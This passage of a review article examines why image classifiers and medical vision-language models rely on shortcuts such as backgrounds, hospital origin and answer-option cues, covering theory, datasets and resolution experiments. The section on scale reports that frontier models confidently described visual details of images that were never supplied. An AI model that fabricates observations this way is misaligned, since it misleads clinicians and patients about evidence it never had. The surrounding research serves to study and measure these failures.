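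The researchers then used Waterbirds, holding the predictivity of the bird at 99% and varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a misleading background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Changing the background's spatial frequencies also changed how much the network relied on the background.

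Their theory covers a very wide network with two layers, for which a standard approximation, the neural tangent kernel, makes the learned function simple enough to analyse. They calculated how sensitive that function is to the amplification of each cue. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero, the difference between them has the same sign as

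α_s² μ_s² − α_c² μ_c²

The network is thus more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and μ. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the network favors the shortcut if it is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the core feature. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples of a class differ little from one another. Hermann and colleagues describe the bias as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. This proof does not support so strong a claim, although the deeper networks in their experiments behaved as the proof predicts.

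### Texture or shape?

Researchers have argued for years about which cues are most available in ordinary photographs. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. They used software to give an object of one class the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually identified the object as a cat, while the networks usually classified it as an elephant.

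Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred textures also carried colour and fragments of shape, and covered the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The objection about the background fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about area. Hermann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks classified more by shape as the background texture faded.

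Instead of making cues conflict, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same images. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

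| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape. The comparison between the columns is less reliable than it looks, because the interventions differ in strength. By their own measurements, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape information, whereas the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Part of the larger drop for shape may therefore reflect the stronger intervention. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces.

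Comparisons within a column avoid the first of these problems. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, while people lost about 2%. These networks do seem to depend on texture more than people do, even if it is not the cue they depend on most. The same ResNet-50 kept far more of its accuracy after modern training, so the architecture alone does not determine the preference. The training data also affect it. In the same tests, networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none, and networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs depended on texture.

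### Simplicity bias

Availability describes which cues win, but not why training favours them. One proposal is that training finds simple rules first and then doesn't go on to find more complex ones. To test this, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In the paper's example of separating white swans from bears, colour needs only one threshold and is right for every bear except polar bears, whereas shape could be right almost every time but needs a much more complicated boundary.

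Their main artificial dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the class perfectly. For one feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. The network did no better than guessing after they shuffled the simple feature, but its performance did not change when they shuffled all 49 others.

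The same result held for images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks' predictions depended on the digit but not the vehicle. In another version of the artificial data, the simple feature was ambiguous for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while the complex features remained perfect. Networks still relied on the simple feature, so simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples removed the bias.

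Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer shows the bias on a simplified version of their data. However, they designed these datasets to have a large gap in simplicity between features, and they only conjecture that the bias extends to real photographs. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also points out that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training, but does not explain why they fail to pick up the better feature later or why they choose one of two equally simple features.

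### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation offers an explanation for why the better feature does not catch up. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the network's output, which is positive when it predicts the first class. The product m = y · f(x) is the margin, and it is large when the network is both right and confident. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

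loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. The size of the slope is 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the margin m is 0 and 0.007 when it is 5. Once the network classifies an image correctly and confidently by its background, that image has almost no further effect on the weights, so the network learns little more from it about the bird.

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn chess from the positions, but once it has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is close to zero and nothing in the book drives further learning. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considered a class where every example has one feature and only some have a second. Learning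 the frequent feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues gave the idea a general mathematical form. They treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights and break the training data into independent directions, which they call features. Each feature j has a strength s_j and a final response z_j*, which measures how far the trained network uses it. Feature i starves feature j if

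dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger leads the network to use feature j less. They prove that this happens for two features when the stronger one also slightly affects the examples that contain the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, two classes and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Strength in this sense combines predictivity and availability, as Hermann and colleagues note, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two caused the starvation.

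A small experiment shows the effect in practice. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two classes of points in a plane that only a curved boundary could separate, and the network learned a curved boundary. They then moved the points slightly so that a straight vertical line could just fit between the classes. The network now learned the straight line and made no use of the points' vertical position, even though the line passed very close to many of them. Longer training, other network designs and the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

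The theory also suggests a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. This prevents the network from becoming very confident from one cue, so the images keep some influence on training. On Colored MNIST, a network trained this way scored 68.4% on the test set. It still used colour, because it was wrong about as often as the standard network when the digits were erased and only colour remained. But it had also learned shape, which usually determined its answer when both cues were present. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test data, so they treat the result as evidence about the mechanism, not as a fair estimate of performance.

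### The maximum-margin account

If most images soon lose their influence, the ones that contradict the shortcut should take over and correct the network. Puli and colleagues argue that a network can deal with such exceptions more cheaply by memorising them. Their toy model has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a shortcut z that equals y in 90% of training examples. The input is

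x = [B · z, y, δ]

The first number is the shortcut, multiplied by a constant B that is larger than 1. The second is the core feature, which equals the label. The rest, δ, is random noise that differs for every example. A linear rule f(x) = w · x could use only the second number and classify every example correctly.

Puli and colleagues trained such a rule, with B set to 10, on 1,000 examples of 300 input values each. They tested it on data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. The rule was right for about 90% of the test examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label and for about 30% of the others. The final loss was close to zero, so training had not got stuck.

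The explanation lies in which of the many perfect rules training selects. Earlier work had shown that when a linear rule can separate the classes completely, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss moves towards the maximum-margin rule. This is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i

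Using the core feature takes a weight of 1, and the square of that weight is 1. Because the shortcut is multiplied by 10 in the input, a weight of 0.1 has the same effect, and its square is only 0.01. The shortcut alone misclassifies the exceptions, but with enough noise values, each exception has a nearly unique pattern, and small weights spread over the noise can correct its classification. Suppose there are 1,000 noise values and 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples. The squared weights of a rule that combines the shortcut with memorised noise then add up to less than 0.2, even after allowing for the disturbance that the noise weights cause in the other examples. That is far below the total of 1 for the core-feature rule, which is right everywhere.

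Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin rule gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature (B · w_z > w_y) when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions, and B is large enough. They show that suitable constants exist but do not give their values. The result holds even for rules with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem does not require a very large model, although a larger one generally has more room to memorise.

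This appears to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear networks have almost no bias towards an amplified cue. The results probably differ because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' examples, the classes overlap and there is no noise to memorise, so one rule fits best and amplifying a cue does not change that rule's answers. In Puli and colleagues' examples, many rules fit perfectly, and which one the network learns depends on the size of the weights. Photographs resemble Puli and colleagues' examples in that large networks can usually classify every training image correctly.

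This account suggests a remedy: give all examples similar margins. In the toy model, when there are more examples than input values, only a rule based on the core feature can give every example exactly the same margin. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that penalise very large margins, including spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs was 70.8% with standard training and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the four losses. They also found that spectral decoupling works in the toy model, even though the model violates an assumption in the analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues, who invented the method. Similar margins may therefore explain why the method helps better than that analysis does.

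This account holds only if the core feature completely determines the label. That is a reasonable assumption for birds and hair colour, but not for many diagnoses, where the signs in the image are uncertain. If the shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature does, a method that makes the network use the core feature more fully would still leave more weight on the shortcut.

### Learning rate, layers and early training

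The training settings can matter as much as the loss. Puli and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. They varied the weight decay and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Worst-group accuracy under standard training differed by more than 20 points between settings. The best run used a large learning rate, and its loss was about the same for images that agreed with the shortcut and images that contradicted it. With a smaller learning rate, the contradicting images had higher losses.

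Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps make training too unstable for the margins to grow, which has much the same effect as penalising them. Their evidence, a comparison of loss curves from two runs, supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. Finding the good setting also required group labels. When they chose settings without those labels, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 72.8% to 57.5%. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported 40.35% for standard training on the same task, against 83.24% with spectral decoupling. The 72.8% from tuned standard training suggests that much of that gap came from the training settings.

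The part of a network responsible is harder to identify. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, and let them share some of their layers. The shortcuts included a small digit in the corner of a photograph and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They varied which layers were exposed to the shortcut to measure how much each part contributed to the errors on clean images.

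A layer can contribute to shortcut learning in two ways. It encodes the shortcut if its output makes later layers more likely to rely on it, and it forgets the core feature if retraining the later layers on clean data cannot restore the lost accuracy. In fine-tuned networks, the early layers contributed mostly to encoding and the deep layers mostly to forgetting, but no single block of layers accounted for either. The pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures. The forgetting is consistent with gradient starvation, because when training does not push a network to use the core feature, it also does little to preserve information about that feature.

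However, a network can learn a shortcut without forgetting anything. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over small photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the class. In one experiment they froze several existing networks and trained only a final classifier on their features. When the texture matched at the chance rate of 10% in training, the classifier recognised 56.9% of objects with a conflicting texture. When the texture always matched, it recognised only 11.4%. Because the features were frozen, they contained the same information about the objects in both cases.

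Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, first with a texture of varying reliability and then on images where the texture was highly predictive. Each cell shows the percentage of conflicting test images that the networks classified by the object, followed by the percentage they classified by the texture:

| Texture matched the class in early training | Before the second stage | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
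|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 30.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 82.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 50% of the time | 15.4 / 55.8 | 0.6 / 98.1 | 0 / 100 |
| 75% of the time | 8.8 / 74.7 | 0.2 / 99.4 | 0 / 100 |
| Always | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Early training with an unreliable texture protected the networks only until the texture became reliable. One pass through the new data removed most of the benefit. Degrading the images while leaving the texture predictive did not help at any stage. The textures were artificial and easy to learn, so networks might learn a weaker cue in real photographs more slowly. But a hospital could reintroduce a shortcut in the same way by fine-tuning a carefully trained model on its own scans, if those scans contain one.

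## Do more data, larger models or pretraining remove the reliance?

Larger datasets, larger networks and pretraining on broad image collections have all raised the average accuracy of image models. Whether they also reduce reliance on shortcuts depends on the source of the extra images, the training method and the cue.

### More images from the same source

Collecting more images from the same source does not change the correlation. A Waterbirds training set ten times as large would contain about 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, but they would still make up 1.2% of the images. The extra exceptions could help somewhat, because a network that kept relying on the background would have to memorise ten times as many.

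A shortcut can increase the amount of data a network needs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task where the label depends on whether two of the inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. The paper proves that that many examples are not enough when a simpler cue also correlates with the label.

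*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a shortcut can lower a regression model's error on new data from the same source.

### Adding a second hospital

Merging data from two hospitals can create a correlation that neither dataset had. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so the hospital an image came from predicts pneumonia when the two are merged.

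For each of nine labels, the researchers trained one DenseNet-121 on images from a single hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital. They tested both networks on held-out images from both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When they held the number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

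The drop could also occur without a hospital shortcut, because adding a hospital with little disease lowers the overall share of diseased patients, which can make a network report disease less often everywhere. Compton and colleagues therefore split the patients into those whose disease status could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and those for whom that prediction would be wrong. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second, as expected if the network relied on the hospital.

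Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved the detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened that of pneumonia, which is harder to recognise. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network gains more from using the hospital as a cue when the disease is difficult to see. Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia network trained jointly on two hospitals' data had the highest AUC at a third. The two results are compatible, because Zech and colleagues tested only one pair of hospitals and did not measure worst-group accuracy.

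The researchers balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing raised it in 45, but only in 33 of those did it exceed the accuracy from training on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26, probably because it reduced the amount of data.

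### A small number of hard images

Which images contain a cue can matter more than how many do. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They estimated how hard each image was from a network's errors early in training. They then added a cue, a line drawn through the image, to 100 images of one class, or 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network.

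When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network mistook nearly every image of another class that had the line for the marked class. When the line was on the 100 easiest, it almost never caused this error. The network picked up the line early in training on the easy images but later stopped relying on it. This is consistent with gradient starvation, because an easy image has little influence on the weights once the network recognises the object in it, while using the line in a hard image still reduces the loss.

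Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in the CelebA celebrity photographs, with a network trained to classify people as male or female. In their training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the easiest made no difference.

If the shortcut is weak, as the glasses are, developers can apply this remedy without identifying it, by removing the hardest images in each class. In Waterbirds, though, the hardest images are mostly those of birds on misleading backgrounds, and the network needs these images to learn to recognize the birds themselves. Pruning Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, but it required group labels.

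Removing images that contain a spurious cue after a network has trained on them may not undo its reliance on the cue. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data with a rare artificial pattern, deleted the examples that contained it and continued for as many passes as the original training. The networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

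### Larger networks and memorised exceptions

A larger network has more capacity to represent the core feature, but also to memorise exceptions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of networks trained with reweighting, which counts images from small groups more heavily so that every group has equal weight. On the CelebA blond-hair task, average accuracy improved with size, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the smallest network to below 40% for the largest ones, which classified every training image correctly.

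For Waterbirds, the researchers kept a pretrained network fixed and varied how many random features a simple classifier computed from the network's output. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 features and at most 57.6% once the classifier was large enough to fit every training image.

The explanation resembles the maximum-margin account of Puli and colleagues, with one difference. In their toy model the core feature was perfect, and the shortcut won because it was amplified. Here the core feature is noisy, so a rule based on it also has to memorise the images in which it is misleading. For a linear model, Sagawa and colleagues compare the squared weights needed to fit all the training data in each case:

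with the shortcut: ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · n_min / σ²

with the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ · n / σ²

Here n is the number of training examples, n_min is the number that contradict the shortcut, σ² is the strength of the noise that the model uses to memorise examples, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Using the shortcut takes a smaller weight norm when exceptions are rare. The full proof assumes that they make up less than about one in 2,000 examples, a far smaller share than in Waterbirds.

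Their simulation has less extreme proportions, with 300 of its 3,000 examples contradicting the shortcut. Because of the noise they added, even the best prediction from the core features would be wrong for about 16% of examples, or roughly 480, so using the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise. In a balanced dataset, the shortcut would be wrong for 1,500 examples, and using the core features would leave fewer to memorise. Larger models did have better worst-group accuracy in the simulation when the groups were balanced.

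*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes this kind of imbalance as a geometric skew. It considers the smallest weights on the core features that classify the training images correctly. If v(S) gives every image a margin of at least 1, and v(S_min) requires that margin only for the exceptions, the relevant ratio is

‖v(S_min)‖ / ‖v(S)‖

When the ratio is close to 0, small weights on the core features are enough to fit the exceptions, and using the shortcut to get the margin on all other examples keeps the weight norm smaller. The paper proves that the maximum-margin rule must then rely substantially on the shortcut. When the ratio is close to 1, the rule makes little use of it.

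A statistical skew, by contrast, comes from how training proceeds. Early in training, every image has a similar influence on the weights, so the many Waterbirds images with matching backgrounds push the network towards using the background. Further training can reduce this reliance, but only slowly, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the network becomes confident. So a network may still rely on the background after long training, even if the maximum-margin rule would ignore it.

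Whether larger networks harm worst-group accuracy depends on how they are trained. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every network size. When they discarded images until all groups were the same size, larger networks had higher average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the training images but raised worst-group accuracy to 84.9%. Reweighting the images did not have this effect because a network that can fit every image, if trained for long enough, learns the same maximum-margin rule whatever the weights.

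### Pretraining on web images

CLIP, a model developed by OpenAI, learned to match images with their captions from 400 million examples. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases that name the possible classes. It therefore had no opportunity to learn the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) nevertheless found that its accuracy depended on the background:

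| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The most likely reason is that waterbirds usually appear near water in web photographs too. Pretraining on more varied images can weaken a correlation specific to one hospital or collection, but the pretraining data will probably also contain correlations that exist in the world.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal, their dataset of unedited photographs of animals in common surroundings and in plausible but unusual ones. The models were notably less accurate in the unusual surroundings, and some networks trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective provides no additional protection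 against spurious features.

The background may not account for the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found gaps of more than 5 points for every CLIP model, but for two of them the gap hardly changed when the background was masked out, staying at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP is less reliable on these photographs but probably overstates how much the background contributes.

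Larger CLIP models seem to be better at rejecting misleading images. *From What to How* (2025) measured how often models scored an image of the correct class above one that contained only a cue associated with that class. Larger models consistently did better. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, except when class names were ambiguous or images contained text, where it did worse. This doesn't contradict the result for reweighted networks, because the CLIP models weren't trained to fit a small dataset with a few exceptions.

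Adapting a pretrained model can also undo its advantage. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet photographs with and without the cues that usually accompany each class. CLIP's robustness fell considerably after the researchers trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. Retraining the final layer on balanced data can instead increase robustness.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that models pretrained without labels also often produced accurate results for the wrong reasons, even though their pretraining had no labels for a cue to predict. This matters because developers build many other systems on top of these models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. It compared heat maps of the models' decisions with annotations of the actual defects. Every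 model relied on the wrong regions in at least some cases, although combining several models reduced the problem. Heat maps alone do not show how much accuracy such models would lose if the misleading cues changed.

### Vision-language models and missing images

Vision-language models combine a language model with an image encoder and can answer written questions about an image. The wording of the question or the answer options may suggest the answer, which gives these models another possible shortcut. A model can therefore score well on a medical test while making little use of the scan.

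Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. These results are not necessarily a fault, because a written case description may be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Guessing would give 20%:

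| | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which was arguably the right response. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the original options must have helped it guess. Gu and colleagues suggest that models had learned which options go with which questions, or had seen some of the published questions during training. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9%, so it was also using visual evidence.

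In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with images that matched one of the wrong options, so that option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, which means it still followed the new image about half the time. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to four frontier models and six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This figure includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 80% on yes-or-no questions with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

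They also trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored the frontier models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark contains textual shortcuts, but it does not show that the frontier models used the same ones.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This drop exaggerates the problem, because the procedure keeps only questions that the models tend to get wrong. With five options per question, it would remove about 49% of the questions even if the three models guessed independently. The researchers say that the scores are suitable only for comparing the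 models used in the cleaning.

Swapping an X-ray for one whose correct answer is the opposite tests more directly whether a model's answers depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audited eight openly available systems, including two language models that received no image. Four systems used the X-ray, but after the swap they repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" regardless of the image.

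### What scale has improved

Newer models answer more medical questions correctly, and Gu and colleagues found that some of this improvement remained after they removed the textual cues. But more capable models still do not reliably detect when the evidence is missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had not supplied, frontier models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and some newer versions did so more often than older ones.

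Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested nine more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. He used software to erase lesions from medical images and asked whether the lesion was present. As a control, he made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The difference between the two responses measures whether a model follows the evidence:

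gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | control edit)

"Refers" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that never reported a lesion would have a gap of 0, and one that reported every real lesion and no erased ones would have a gap of 1. The nine models had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. They detected most of the real lesions but also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones.

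Some of those reports may have been reasonable, since two trainee physicians who did not know which images Gurram had edited still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Most of these readings were of images other than colonoscopies, so the colonoscopy results are more reliable. The frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps in colonoscopy images.

Gurram also trained a much smaller model, with about 4 billion parameters, on pairs of edited and unedited images. It reported 1% of the erased polyps and had an overall gap of 0.76. He designed both the model and the test, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The model failed to detect any of 48 pneumothoraces in images from a new source. Gurram attributed this partly to the first stage of training, which included only four positive examples. After he added more cases and retrained it, the model detected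 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients.

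## Does higher resolution make the reliance stronger or weaker?

Higher resolution could strengthen or weaken a network's reliance on shortcuts. It keeps small core features visible, such as a thin fracture line or a nodule (a small round spot in the lung), which makes shortcuts less necessary. But it also preserves small markers and fine traces of the scanner, which the network can use as additional shortcuts.

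Comparing log-odds shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose that in a full-size image the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time (log-odds 2.20) and a coarse cue, such as overall brightness, does so 80% of the time (1.39). When the two disagree, the best rule follows the core feature. If shrinking the image blurs the core feature until it is right only 70% of the time (0.85), the best rule follows brightness instead, because brightness is still right 80% of the time.

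If the brightness is replaced with a fine mark that is right 95% of the time (log-odds 2.94) and disappears when the image is shrunk, the best rule follows the mark in the full-size image and the core feature in the small one.

Higher resolution may make both pneumothorax and a spurious cue for it, the chest tube used to treat it, easier to detect. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), which introduced a pretrained network for chest X-rays, lists pneumothorax and chest tubes as findings that require fine-grained analysis of texture. Extra pixels would therefore help a network detect the tube as well as the edge of the collapsed lung.

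Generated images can contain traces that appear only with more pixels. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) tested detectors on real and generated medical images. Most were fairly inaccurate at 32 by 32 pixels, and all were very accurate at 128 by 128. Part of the improvement may come from the generator, which matched the real images less closely at higher resolutions. These traces are legitimate evidence for a detector, but they would be a shortcut for a diagnostic classifier if its developers had added generated images of a rare disease to the training data.

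Shrinking an image does not reliably remove traces of its origin. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals was almost perfect on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing can also add a trace. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) reports that a network can easily tell whether a photograph was 2,048 or 1,536 pixels wide before being shrunk to a common size.

### How small a nodule becomes

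Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH chest X-rays at five sizes, from 64 by 64 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, the size at which the NIH released them. The network had to recognise 14 findings. For eight of these, some test images come with a box drawn around the finding. The average nodule box covers 5,527 square pixels of the largest image:

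share of the image: 5,527 / 1,024² = 0.53%

width of a square box with that area: √5,527 ≈ 74 pixels

width at 256 by 256: 74 / 4 ≈ 19 pixels

width at 64 by 64: 74 / 16 ≈ 5 pixels

The nodule's share of the image stays at 0.53%, but the number of pixels inside the box falls from 5,527 to about 345 and then to about 22. An enlarged heart, with an average box 429 pixels wide, still spans 27 pixels in the smallest image. If small images harm accuracy by erasing core features, nodules should suffer most:

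| Finding | Box width at 64 / 256 / 1,024 | AUC at 64 | AUC at 256 | AUC at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 5 / 19 / 74 | 0.669 | 0.761 | 0.803 |
| Mass | 14 / 56 / 224 | 0.765 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Pneumothorax | 15 / 59 / 235 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.877 |
| Enlarged heart | 27 / 107 / 429 | 0.858 | 0.906 | 0.908 |
| Mean of all 14 findings | | 0.775 | 0.827 | 0.842 |

Between 256 and 1,024 pixels, the AUC rose by 0.042 for nodules and by 0.002 for enlarged hearts. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found a similar pattern between 224 and 512 pixels, with the largest average gains for small, localised findings and for those that depend on a sharp boundary.

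Higher resolution does not always improve performance, however. In Wollek and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 14 findings had a slightly lower AUC at 512 pixels than at 256. Sabottke and Spieler had earlier tested sizes from 32 to 600 pixels and got their best results between 256 and 448. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) includes a table of results from another study, which tested sizes up to 2,048 pixels. In that study, DenseNet-121 had an AUC for lung lesions of 73.8% at 256 pixels, 75.0% at 512, 74.5% at 1,024 and 73.8% at 2,048. All nine findings in the table had a lower AUC at 2,048 pixels than at 1,024.

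One reason may be that a network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels. Enlarging an image changes both how much of a lesion each filter covers and how much detail the lesion contains. *Size Matters* (2021) argues that the relationship between resolution and accuracy is an artefact of how object size interacts with a network's architecture. A network designed for 224-pixel photographs may suit lesions of some sizes better than others.

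A higher AUC also doesn't show that a network relies less on shortcuts. The pneumothorax AUC rose from 0.858 to 0.877 between 256 and 1,024 pixels, on images from the same NIH collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax test cases. A clearer view of either the lung edge or the drain would produce such a gain. Testing the cases with and without drains separately at each resolution would distinguish these explanations.

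### Do small images force a network to use shortcuts?

Wollek and colleagues argue that they do. They made Grad-CAM heat maps for the networks, drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared these with the annotated boxes. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated one (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) was at least 0.1. The networks trained at 64, 128 and 256 pixels located none of the 18 annotated nodules. The network trained at 512 pixels located five, and the one trained at 1,024 located 11.

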